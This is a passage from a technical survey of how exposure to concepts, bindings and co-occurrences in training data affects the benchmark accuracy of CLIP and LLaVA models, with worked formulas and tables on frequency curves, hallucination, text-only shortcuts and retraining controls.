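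LLaVA-1.5 names objects more accurately when their class names occur more often in its training text. Zhang and colleagues showed it ImageNet photographs and asked what type of object was in each. It was right 82.7% of the time for classes whose names occur more than 10,000 times in that text, and 3.0% of the time for classes whose names occur fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76, whether they counted occurrences in all the training text or only in the instruction-tuning set.

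The model's image encoder already distinguished most of the rare classes. When CLIP alone chose from the list of ImageNet names, its accuracy showed no such correlation with the frequencies in LLaVA's data (−0.13). A simple classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5's internal features identified the right class 77.1% of the time, while the model itself named it only 22.8% of the time. The model had learned the visual distinctions in pretraining, but later training had not taught it to name the classes. The correlation disappeared (−0.02) once Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet, where every class has a similar number of photographs, which is hard to explain if the rare classes were simply harder to recognize.

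The figure of 3.0% makes the model look less capable than it is. An answer counted only if it contained the class name, so "a dog" would be wrong for a Yorkshire terrier. When Zhang and colleagues listed possible names in the question, accuracy depended heavily on how many they listed:

| Names listed in the question | LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3% |
| 5 | 92.3% |
| 20 | 82.0% |
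| 100 | 46.6% |
| none (open question) | 22.8% |

A multiple-choice benchmark with a few dissimilar options relies mainly on distinctions that the encoder learned in pretraining, so concepts absent from fine-tuning may cause little trouble. An open question also requires the model to produce the concept's name, which depends much more on fine-tuning. For the same concepts, the accuracy gap could therefore be large on open questions and almost zero on multiple-choice ones.

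*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) measured how well LLaVA-type models identify object parts at each layer and found no clear correlation with how often the parts occur in LLaVA's training data. Some rare parts were easy to identify. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model can encode a distinction that seldom appears in its output.

Some concepts also appear far more often than others within a fine-tuning set. Song, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, found that the rarest 98% of object types in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data account for only 10% of the examples. On MME and on POPE, another benchmark of yes/no questions, the model's mistakes involved rarer things than its correct answers did. When the researchers removed some examples of common things and generated new examples of rare ones, LLaVA-1.5's average score on 11 benchmarks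 rose by 4.36% in relative terms, with no more training data. Newer collections have the same imbalance. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* reports that it is pronounced in all eight source datasets examined.

A seen-unseen test can account for frequency by dividing concepts into several frequency ranges instead of two groups, as in the table of CLIP results, and by counting pretraining and fine-tuning examples separately. In the regression from the previous section, log₁₀(1 + n) for each type of exposure can replace the seen label, where n is the number of examples. Adding 1 keeps concepts with no examples in the analysis. If the pretraining data is private, counts from a public web collection can serve as a rough substitute, since concept frequencies are correlated across collections.

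### Two readings of the curve

Udandarao and colleagues see the curve as evidence against "zero-shot" ability. In a talk about the paper, they explain that the term originally described tests whose classes were absent from the training data, which CLIP's developers could not guarantee for a huge web collection. If accuracy depends on how often each concept occurred in training, a high score on common concepts is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones and overstates the model's general ability.

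Ordinary learning could produce the same curve, since ten thousand images of buses show more angles and colours than ten do. A model that needs ten times as many examples for each further gain learns inefficiently, but it isn't necessarily copying answers.

The shape of the curve cannot settle this. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies networks that classify artificial data built from rules, some common and some rare. If rule frequencies follow a power law with exponent a, the error on P training examples falls as

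error ∝ P^(−a/(a+1))

Simple models of pure memorisation give the same exponent, but the networks in this study cannot succeed by memorisation alone, because a complete example is extremely unlikely to recur. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) makes the more general point that three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a curve doesn't reveal what a system has learned. Both works plot performance against total training or experience, not against the frequency of each concept, so they apply here only by analogy.

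Other evidence can show whether a model memorized examples or learned the concept. If it memorized examples, the link between accuracy and the number of training examples should weaken when the training data contains no images similar to the test images, and training on a concept should help little with new kinds of question. If it learned the concept, the link should remain without similar images, and the training should also help with new kinds of question.

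The available results mostly favour learning. The trend remained after 50 million similar pairs were removed. Zhang and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet's photographs and class names together with the model's original instruction data. They then tested it on ImageWikiQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that ask, for example, where the animal in a picture comes from, without naming the object. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 49.8%, although the added text consisted only of class names. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that the separate frequencies of two objects predict how well CLIP handles them together, which also suggests that it learns each object as a reusable concept. However, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that accuracy also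 depends on how often the concepts occur together.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), a study of text-only models, suggests how more examples might lead a model to learn something general. It examined relations between a subject and an object, such as a star and its constellation. The more often such pairs occurred together in pretraining, the more likely the model was to represent the relation in a simple, uniform way (a correlation of 0.82). But the model could also answer well without such a representation. With five examples in the prompt, it answered 84% of the constellation questions correctly, although the pairs occurred together only about 21 times on average.

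Udandarao and colleagues' warning about rare concepts still applies despite this kind of learning. Luo and colleagues tested 37 CLIP-type models on unusual concepts. On the harder part of their benchmark, the average recognition rate was 51.4% for models released in 2024 and 52.4% for those released in 2025. They did not count training examples, so rarity is only one possible reason for the low rates.

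### Familiar objects and false "yes" answers

More exposure can also lower accuracy. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) studied cases in which a VLM reports an object that isn't in the picture. The researchers suspected that models would wrongly report the objects that appear most often in fine-tuning sets based on COCO, which contain some objects far more often than others.

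They asked four VLMs, including the original LLaVA, to describe COCO images and measured how many of the invented objects were frequent ones:

HR_A@k = (1/n) × Σᵢ Hit@k(i) / Hallucinated(i)

In this hit ratio, n is the number of images, Hallucinated(i) is the number of objects the model hallucinates for image i, and Hit@k(i) is how many of those are among the k most frequent objects in COCO. If a model hallucinates a person, a chair, a kite and a toaster, and only the first two are in the top 10, the image contributes 2/4 = 0.5 to HR_A@10. A second ratio, HR_C@k(o), uses images that contain object o and counts the hallucinated objects that are among the k objects that most often appear with o.

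For the four models, the average share of hallucinated objects that were among COCO's 10 most common categories (HR_A@10) was between 0.42 and 0.55. It would be about 0.125 if the models hallucinated all 80 categories equally often. In images with a dining table, the average share that were among the 10 objects most often found with dining tables in COCO (HR_C@10) was between 0.56 and 0.66. Li and colleagues used COCO frequencies as a stand-in for those in each model's fine-tuning set. People and chairs are also common in pretraining data and in real rooms, so these ratios don't show that fine-tuning alone caused the errors.

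Li and colleagues then built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions name an object that is present, and the other half name an absent object chosen in one of three ways. The results for InstructBLIP, the best model they tested, show how much that choice affects accuracy. Because the two halves are equal, the accuracy on absent objects can be calculated from the published figures.

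| How the absent objects were chosen | Accuracy, object present | Accuracy, object absent | Overall accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.9% | 83.5% | 88.7% | 55.2% |
| Most frequent in the dataset | 93.9% | 68.8% | 81.4% | 62.6% |
| Most often found with the objects present | 93.3% | 55.4% | 74.4% | 69.0% |

Choosing frequent objects lowered accuracy on the absent ones by about 15 points. The same readiness to say "yes" to a familiar object gives the right answer when the object is there. In a seen-unseen comparison, the two effects can cancel out. Let h be the share of "yes" answers when the object is present, f the share when it is absent, and w the share of questions whose object is present. If w is the same in both groups,

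gap = w × (h_seen − h_unseen) − (1 − w) × (f_seen − f_unseen)

Suppose a model outputs "yes" for 95% of seen objects that are present and 30% of those that are absent. For unseen objects, the rates are 75% and 10%.

| Questions whose object is present | Seen accuracy | Unseen accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 78% | +12 points |
| 50% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 0 |
| 20% | 75% | 87% | −12 points |

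The model distinguishes present from absent objects equally well in both groups, since h − f is 65 points in each. The only difference is that it answers "yes" more often for seen objects. Whether exposure appears to raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged therefore depends on the mix of questions about present and absent objects.

A benchmark with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions can still have unequal numbers within each group. In the version of POPE that uses the most frequent absent objects, a split by frequency would put nearly all the "no" questions in the frequent group, leaving the rare group with almost only "yes" questions. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every version, so its accuracy on any group would be close to the share of "yes" questions in it. A tester should therefore report accuracy separately for present and absent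 objects, or compare h − f between the seen and unseen groups.

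## Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

Almost every common object and attribute occurs somewhere in a large fine-tuning set, so a split by single concept leaves few unseen items. But a list of 1,000 objects and 50 attributes, or 1,050 concepts, allows 50,000 attribute-object pairs. A training set can contain every concept and still lack most of the pairs. For example, many photographs show bananas or blue things, but few show a blue banana.

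A binding is an attribute attached to a particular object, such as "blue banana". A model that has learned "blue" and "banana" separately should recognise a blue banana, but one that has learned "yellow banana" as a unit may answer "yellow" whatever the photograph shows. Splitting a benchmark by binding can distinguish these two models, whereas a concept split would put the blue banana in the seen group for both.

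### A split by binding

*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (Peng, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published example of a full seen-unseen test. Developers have fine-tuned many versions of CLIP to match attributes with the right objects, and each new version tends to score higher than the last. Peng and colleagues examined whether these versions can handle new attribute-object combinations or have memorised the ones in their training data. They split test items by combination of concepts and studied exposure during fine-tuning, not pretraining.

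Their first experiment used synthetic data, for which they knew which bindings counted as seen. If a training set contains red cars and white buses but no green cars or purple buses, the three groups look like this:

| Group | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Fully seen | a red car and a white bus |
| Partly unseen | a red car and a purple bus |
| Fully unseen | a green car and a purple bus |

Across nine CLIP models, accuracy was highest on the fully seen group, lower on the partly unseen group, and lowest on the fully unseen group. A model that could attach any known attribute to any known object should score about the same on all three. Difficulty is also a less likely explanation for the drop when the data is synthetic, because the researchers choose the combinations instead of relying on those people happen to photograph.

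### Familiar captions as a shortcut

Peng and colleagues then turned to existing benchmarks, starting with the attribute task in ARO, a widely used test of whether models understand how words in a caption fit together. Each item has one photograph and two captions, and the model is right if it gives the correct caption the higher similarity score. For a photograph of a yellow banana on a blue plate, the captions might be "the yellow banana and the blue plate" and "the blue banana and the yellow plate". Both contain the same words, so recognising a banana, a plate and two colours isn't enough to choose between them.

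The researchers used COCO as a stand-in for the models' fine-tuning data and checked which bindings occur in it. COCO overlapped with 79.8% of the correct captions but only 41.8% of the swapped ones. Correct captions describe real photographs and mostly contain ordinary bindings, while swapping the attributes often produces odd ones.

A program could exploit this difference without looking at the picture. It would choose the caption that overlaps with COCO, and guess when both captions do or neither does. If P_c is the share of correct captions that overlap and P_w the share of wrong ones,

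accuracy = 1/2 + (P_c − P_w)/2 = 0.5 + (0.798 − 0.418)/2 = 69%

This is 19 points above chance, assuming each caption either overlaps or doesn't. A fine-tuned model that gives higher scores to familiar bindings could gain in the same way, and its developers might mistake the gain for better binding.

Whether familiarity helps depends on the item. The examples below assume that the fine-tuning data contains yellow bananas and blue plates but no blue bananas or yellow plates.

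| Bindings in the fine-tuning data | Correct caption | Swapped caption | Familiarity favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the correct caption's | yellow banana, blue plate | blue banana, yellow plate | the right answer |
| only the swapped caption's | blue banana, yellow plate | yellow banana, blue plate | the wrong answer |
| all four | red car, white bus | white car, red bus | neither |
| none | striped ocarina, mossy trombone | mossy ocarina, striped trombone | neither |

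Peng and colleagues recommend reporting scores on items where all bindings overlap with COCO and on items where none do. In either group, a model can't identify the correct caption by choosing the familiar one. When they restricted ARO to these items, the ranking of the models changed.

Familiarity shortcuts can change how models rank. In a hypothetical benchmark, 70% of the items have such a shortcut. Model A gets 92% of those right and 60% of the rest, while model B gets 80% and 75%. Model A leads overall, with 82.4% against 78.5%, but is 15 points behind on the items without the shortcut.

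The second row of the table, where only the wrong caption is familiar, provides a further check. A model that relies on familiarity should do especially badly there, whereas a model that binds attributes to objects should do about as well as it does elsewhere.

#### Limits of the COCO comparison

Peng and colleagues call their all-or-none splits "shortcut-free", which is a little too strong. Even if all four bindings occur in COCO, "red bus" may occur hundreds of times and "white bus" only a few. A model could still choose the more familiar caption, because the splits are based on whether a binding occurs, not how often.

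COCO also represents the fine-tuning data of some models better than others. Some versions of CLIP were fine-tuned on COCO captions, but several used other collections. As with single concepts, a binding missing from COCO may still have occurred in CLIP's pretraining data, so a drop in scores on bindings missing from COCO may understate the effect of exposure.

Only 1.2% of the items in ARO's attribute task share no binding with COCO. ARO has 58,685 items across all its tasks (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025, *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*), so the no-overlap group has at most about 700. At 60% accuracy, 700 independent items give a 95% interval of ±3.6 points, which is too wide to rank models with similar scores. For example, three fine-tuned versions of CLIP are within a point of one another on ARO, in scores collected in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*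 (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026). Scoring the models on the same items narrows the interval for their difference, but repeated bindings widen it.

Scores were also lower on unseen bindings than on seen ones in two other benchmarks, BiVLC and VisMin, though the results were noisier. Like ARO, both use ordinary benchmark material, where unseen bindings may be harder for other reasons. The synthetic experiment is therefore better evidence than ARO that exposure matters, though ARO better supports the claim that exposure can raise a published score.

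### Scoring well without the image

A model may also reject a swapped caption because it is implausible English, whether or not its fine-tuning data contained the correct binding. For example, a reader can reject one wrong caption in ARO, "The park is playing in the boy", without seeing the photograph. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues examined 17 benchmarks of this general kind.

To test how well a model could do from text alone, they gave Llama 2 only the captions. They added up the log-probabilities that Llama 2 assigned to each caption's tokens and chose the caption with the higher total. Every extra token lowers the total, so this rule favours short captions. Dividing the total by the number of tokens removes this automatic advantage. The researchers also trained a captioning model, BlindCap, and tested it without images. The BlindCap versions in the table were trained on captions alone.

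| Model | Uses the image | SugarCrepe | VALSE | VL-Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | no | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP | yes | 72.9% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Llama 2, total log-probability | no | 70.9% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| Llama 2, average per token | no | 52.5% | 65.4% | 58.3% |
| BlindCap | no | 78.8% | 60.3% | 79.1% |
| BlindCap, fine-tuned on COCO | no | 82.3% | 62.8% | 78.2% |

On each benchmark, at least one text-only model did better than CLIP. Caption length explains part of this. In one part of SugarCrepe, the wrong caption adds an object to the correct one. Llama 2 got 92.0% of these items right when captions were compared by total log-probability, but only 16.3% when they were compared by average log-probability per token, since the longer captions tended to be more predictable per token.

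SugarCrepe filtered its captions with a grammar model to prevent such shortcuts. This removed the clues that the grammar model could use, and that model scores only 52.7% on the finished benchmark. But Flan-T5, another text-only model, scores 79.5% using clues that remained.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to contamination. Fine-tuning BlindCap on COCO raised its score by 3.5 points on SugarCrepe, which comes from COCO, and lowered it by 0.9 points on VL-Checklist, which draws on other datasets. On SugarCrepe items where the wrong caption replaces one object with another, the score rose from 58.2% to 71.1%. BlindCap received no test photographs, so it couldn't have recognised any. Learning from COCO's captions which ones are typical of the dataset was enough to raise its score.

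Plausible English and familiar bindings are hard to separate. "Yellow banana" is common in COCO and also likely under any language model. Peng and colleagues' restricted items remove the difference in COCO overlap, but even when neither caption contains a COCO binding, one can still sound more natural than the other. A tester can run a text-only model on the same items as a baseline. If it scores about 50%, it can't identify the correct caption from the text alone. If it scores 70%, a CLIP model's 75% is much less impressive.

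Changing the task can rule out text-only shortcuts. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues recommend giving the model two images and two captions and counting the answer as right only if every match is correct. A program that ignores the images will choose the same caption for both, so it always gets one wrong.

### COCO-tuned models on COCO-derived benchmarks

Six of the 17 benchmarks take material from COCO, which is also commonly used to fine-tune CLIP. Kargi and colleagues used 16 benchmarks to test versions of CLIP fine-tuned on different data. They included NegCLIP, which trains CLIP on COCO captions together with shuffled versions that the model must reject. They also included FSC-CLIP, a later method with one version fine-tuned on COCO and another on CC3M, a collection of web captions.

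| Benchmark | Source of images | CLIP | NegCLIP (COCO) | FSC-CLIP (COCO) | FSC-CLIP (CC3M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO | Visual Genome, GQA, COCO, Flickr | 48.5% | 82.4% | 86.0% | 80.4% |
| VL-Checklist | Visual Genome and others | 67.1% | 74.0% | 76.8% | 78.0% |
| ColorSwap | image generators | 60.7% | 55.3% | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Winoground | Getty Images | 29.8% | 30.5% | 32.8% | 29.2% |

Shared source material cannot explain most of FSC-CLIP's improvements after fine-tuning. The model gained 37.5 points on ARO after fine-tuning on COCO and 31.9 points, about 85% as much, after fine-tuning on CC3M instead. On SugarCrepe, which comes entirely from COCO, both versions scored 85.2%.

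Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from a similar comparison. They fine-tuned their own method, LABCLIP, separately on COCO and CC3M. The CC3M version did slightly worse than the COCO version on some benchmarks, which they expected because COCO is more similar to the tests, but it still did much better than CLIP. They took this as evidence that LABCLIP had improved at binding, rather than just benefiting from training on similar data.

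The comparison does not fully support that inference. CC3M and COCO come from different sources, but both contain ordinary bindings such as "green grass", so a model fine-tuned on either could score higher by choosing the familiar caption. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh later worked on Peng and colleagues' study, which checks for this problem by examining the bindings themselves.

Training on a benchmark's type of wrong answer may affect scores even more than training on its images. NegCLIP learned to reject shuffled captions, and many of ARO's wrong captions reorder the words of the correct one. NegCLIP gained 33.9 points on ARO but only 0.7 on Winoground, where people wrote both captions, and it lost 5.4 points on ColorSwap. A general improvement in binding should have raised all three scores.

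### CREPE's split by compound

Ma, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *CREPE*, had already split a benchmark by combination of concepts, but based on pretraining data. They call a single object, attribute or relation an atom, and a compound joins either an attribute with an object ("black dog") or two objects through a relation ("man hugs child"). They parsed the captions of CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M to extract atoms and compounds, and made a separate split for models trained on each collection.

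| Group | Rule for the correct caption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seen compounds | every compound occurs in the training captions | yellow banana |
| Unseen compounds | every atom occurs, but at least one compound doesn't | blue banana |
| Unseen atoms | at least one atom doesn't occur | blue ocarina, if no caption mentions ocarinas |

Their "unseen compounds" group, unlike Peng and colleagues' fully unseen group, includes any caption with at least one new compound, even if its other compounds are familiar.

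The model had to pick the correct caption for part of a Visual Genome photograph. One type of wrong caption changes a single atom, so "a grill on top of the porch" becomes "a grill underneath the porch". The other type joins two altered compounds, so "a pink car" becomes "a blue car and a pink toy". The table shows how much accuracy fell from seen to unseen compounds.

| Wrong captions offered | Models trained on CC-12M or YFCC-15M | Models trained on LAION-400M |
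|---|---|---|
| one atom changed | 3 to 6 points | 6 to 9.4 points |
| two altered compounds | little or none | little or none |
| both types together | 1 to 5 points | up to 7.9 points |

The CC-12M and YFCC-15M models had lower accuracy overall, and Ma and colleagues suggest that this left less room for a drop. LAION's unseen group may also be harder, because a compound missing from 400 million captions is likely to be stranger than one missing from 12 million. The smaller drops for CC-12M and YFCC-15M therefore don't show that those models generalise better.

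Ma and colleagues think the captions with two altered compounds were easier because they contain more errors for a model to detect. These captions are also always longer than the correct one, which gives a model a clue unrelated to familiar compounds.

The ARO results suggest another explanation for the drops in the first row. CREPE sorts examples into seen and unseen groups using only the correct caption. In the seen group, a wrong caption with a changed atom may contain a compound that is missing from the training data, so choosing the more familiar caption helps. In the unseen group, the correct caption also contains a compound missing from the training data, so choosing the more familiar caption helps less or even leads to the wrong answer. Accuracy would then drop even if the model understood both groups of images equally well. Labelling the wrong captions as seen or unseen too would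 show how much of the drop comes from this effect.

### How often two concepts occur together

A combination can also be rare without being absent. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie ranked pairs of words by how often they occur together in LAION-400M's captions. Raw counts would mostly have measured how common each word is, so they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the observed frequency of a pair with the frequency expected by chance:

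PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. In a set of one million captions, for example, 1,000 might mention a banana, 30,000 yellow and 50,000 blue.

| Pair | Captions expected by chance | Captions found | PMI (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow, banana | 30 | 600 | log(600/30) = 3.0 |
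| blue, banana | 50 | 5 | log(5/50) = −2.3 |

"Blue" is more common than "yellow" in this example, yet its PMI with "banana" is much lower. A pair that never occurs would give the logarithm of zero, so Qu and Xie added a small constant to the counts. PMI doesn't measure binding (which attribute belongs to which object), so the caption "a banana on a blue plate" counts as a co-occurrence of "blue" and "banana" even though the banana is yellow.

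The researchers first tested CLIP on 200,000 generated images, each showing an object from ImageNet's classes with another concept. Accuracy at naming the ImageNet object was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. As with the frequency curves, this correlation describes averages rather than single answers. The image generator may also have drawn unusual pairs less well, though the researchers judged the images realistic.

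Their second experiment controls better for difficulty. They took ordinary ImageNet photographs and pasted a small picture of another object into each, at most a tenth the size of the original image. The main object stayed the same, but CLIP's accuracy at naming it varied with PMI, with a gap of 10 points and a correlation of 0.75. This is good evidence that the combination of objects affects accuracy, but it doesn't show whether an unexpected second object lowers accuracy or an expected one raises it, as a tennis ball might when the main object is a racket.

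Fine-tuning CLIP on similarly edited photographs cut the gap on new edited photographs from 10 points to 1, but barely changed the relation between PMI and accuracy on the generated images. The model had adapted to edited photographs without getting better at rare pairs in general.

Qu and Xie also trained and tested a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose image encoder had learned from LAION-400M. They averaged PMI over all pairs of concepts in each question and its correct answer. The accuracy gap between the 5% of questions with the highest average PMI and the 5% with the lowest was 15 points on both TextVQA, which asks about text in images, and VQAv2's open questions. It was 4 points on VQAv2's yes/no questions.

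The gaps are hard to interpret for two reasons. LLaVA-1.5 was also fine-tuned on VQAv2 questions, and pairs that are common in LAION are probably common there too. Including the answer in the PMI also favours predictable answers. "What colour is the banana?" with the answer "yellow" has a high PMI, and a model could guess the answer from the question alone.

The researchers found that LLaVA-1.5 was more likely to output "yes" when the concepts in a question often occur together, and they describe this as a bias independent of the image. However, they measured it on questions whose correct answer was "yes", where better recognition would also produce more "yes" answers. As with POPE's questions about absent objects, the rate of false "yes" answers is needed to distinguish bias from better recognition.

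### Predicting success on new combinations

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, by Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, gives a more favourable picture of CLIP. They used two retrieval benchmarks, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, and selected images and captions whose objects all occur in a model's pretraining data but never all in the same example.

They predicted accuracy from the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies:

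f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(o_n))^(1/n)

If one object has a million training examples and another has 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000. Another 100 examples of the rare object would raise the mean by 41%, while another 100 of the common one would hardly change it. This fits the idea that the least familiar object limits the result. If a model has to recognise both objects to find the right picture, its chance of success is roughly the product of its chances of recognising each one.

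The prediction worked across several architectures and pretraining datasets, including a synthetic one. CLIP did about as well on new combinations of objects as on known ones when finding the image for a caption, but slightly worse on the new ones when finding the caption for an image. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns each object separately and can recombine them.

The researchers define a new combination broadly. A photograph of a dog, a bench, a kite, a bicycle and a pizza counts as new if no training example contains all five, even if every pair is common. In the image-to-caption task, 89% to 98% of the items counted as new, but many of them may have contained only familiar pairs. The researchers leave open how to account for pairs.

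### Where the findings agree and clash

All these results are consistent with CLIP recognising known objects in new combinations. Researchers disagree about how independently it recognises each object. Wiedemer and colleagues say that it can disentangle objects that usually appear together, while Qu and Xie say that it struggles to. The experiment with pasted pictures favours Qu and Xie, because it changes the accompanying object and keeps the main one. But a loss of 10 points between the extremes is still compatible with considerable independent learning. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), which controlled the classes that CLIP trained on, also found that CLIP can generalise to new combinations, but weakly.

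Much of the remaining difference comes from the tasks. In Wiedemer and colleagues' retrieval test, the model has to find a match among many images or captions, and most of the alternatives show or name other objects. A model can often succeed by identifying the objects, without working out which attribute belongs to which. ARO offers a wrong caption with the same words in a different order, so identifying the objects and attributes is not enough. CLIP could therefore do well with a new combination of a banana and a trombone and still fail to tell a blue banana beside a yellow trombone from a yellow banana beside a blue trombone. Wiedemer and colleagues expect attribute binding in scenes with several objects to be harder to predict.

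A stricter experiment would combine the two designs. It would use pairs of objects that never occur together in training, add a wrong caption with the attributes swapped, and check that neither caption is more familiar or plausible than the other. If accuracy stayed high, the model would have learned something about binding that applies to new pairs.

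## Removing concepts from the training data and retraining

A split by concept or by binding compares accuracy on different test items, so a difference in difficulty can always account for part of the gap. Retraining removes this problem. The tester trains one version of the model with the examples of a concept and another version without them, then gives both the same items. A blurred photograph of a zebra is equally blurred for both. In the earlier formula Δ = E + D, the difficulty term D disappears, which leaves the effect of exposure:

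E = accuracy of the model trained with the concept − accuracy of the model trained without it

### Costs and controls

Testing each set of concepts takes at least one extra training run. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment on FineVision, a run took about 20 hours on 32 H100 processors, or 640 processor-hours, for a model with only 460 million parameters. Testing 100 concepts one at a time would take 100 runs, so researchers usually remove several concepts together. They also need the training data, which rules out most commercial models. A result from a small retrained model may not hold for a large one.

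Removing a concept also shrinks the training set, which can lower accuracy on everything. The tester therefore needs a third version of the model, trained after removing an equal number of unrelated examples. Here are invented figures for a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, 5,000 of which show zebras:

| Training data | Accuracy on zebra questions |
|---|---|
| all 100,000 examples | 80% |
| without 5,000 random examples of other things | 77% |
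| without the 5,000 zebra examples | 62% |

The first and last rows differ by 18 points, of which 3 come from having less data and 15 from training on zebras. The examples removed for the control should differ from the zebra examples only in concept. If most of the zebra examples ask for a count, removing them also removes training in counting, so the control should remove the same number of counting questions about other things.

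Scores also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Bai and colleagues trained models on three random 5% samples of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.1 to 1.4 points across benchmarks, excluding MME, which uses a larger scale. A one-point difference between two runs could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Removing images that match the test sets

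Wiedmann and colleagues compared FineVision with three earlier open fine-tuning collections. They searched each collection for images from 66 test sets, using a copy detector with a similarity threshold of 0.95, and removed the matches. They then retrained the same small VLM on each cleaned collection and measured how far its average score on 11 benchmarks fell.

| Collection | Images | Share flagged | Average score before removal | Drop after removal |
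|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 38.9 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 35.9 | 2.7 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 44.6 | 3.7 |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 49.6 | 1.6 |

The main text gives the drops in percentage points, while the appendix gives them as percentages. If they are percentages of the original score, FineVision's drop is 0.8 points. On either reading, copied images don't explain FineVision's lead, because the lead grows when they are removed. If the drops are in percentage points, its lead over Cambrian-7M grows from 5.0 to 7.1 points.

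The number of flagged images is a poor guide to the size of the drop. FineVision has about 176,000 and The Cauldron about 61,000, yet the drop is larger for The Cauldron. One reason may be that training repeats The Cauldron's copies more often. A run of 20,000 steps covers FineVision a little more than once, but The Cauldron has less than a tenth as many examples, so a run of the same length would repeat each copy many times. Many of FineVision's matches may also come from test sets that don't affect the average score, since the search covered 66 test sets and the average includes only 11 benchmarks.

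It is uncertain how much of each drop comes from copying, partly because Wiedmann and colleagues did not retrain on collections that had lost the same number of random images. Losing 1% to 3% of the data at random would probably matter little, but the flagged images were not a random sample. The detector also flagged some charts that share a template but show different numbers, so removing the matches took away legitimate practice with that type of chart. Removing the flagged images would have eliminated few concepts, since buses, for example, also appear in many other photographs. The drops therefore measure exposure to matching images and provide little evidence about exposure to concepts.

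#### CLIP without its closest matches

Removing images from pretraining data is also possible, but training a single CLIP model can take several days on eight A100 processors. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined why CLIP does well on unusual pictures of ImageNet's classes, such as sketches. Web collections like LAION contain many sketches, so CLIP may have trained on very similar ones.

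Comparing test sketches with and without similar training images seems to support this explanation. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identified 35% of the sketches that had no similar picture in the dataset, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. But a typical drawing of a dog is probably both easier to recognise and more likely to have similar pictures on the web, so part of this 34-point gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

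Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the most similar images and retrained CLIP. To decide how similar was too similar, they used ImageNet's training photographs as a yardstick. For each test image t, they removed every LAION image x for which

s(t, x) > the largest value of s(t, z) over all ImageNet training images z

where s is the cosine similarity between two images' CLIP vectors. None of the remaining LAION images was closer to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet photograph was. They began with a deduplicated set of 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training photographs to it.

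| Training data | Images removed | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | Art and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| without close matches to the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| without close matches to the renditions | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

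Removing the closest matches to the sketches from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on them by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet that does equally well on ordinary photographs would be expected to identify about 14% of the sketches, so the closest matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The 5.4-point drop is unlikely to come simply from training on less data, because accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. In a separate experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 50, 100 or 150 million images. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the most similar images first than when they removed images at random.

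However, they removed images without removing any concept entirely. The training data still contained ImageNet photographs of all the tested classes and sketches that were less similar to the test images. According to *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues later removed all images other than natural photographs, and CLIP's performance on unusual images fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. Sketches and drawings as a group seem to matter a great deal, even though those most similar to the test images contribute little.

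### Removing whole concepts

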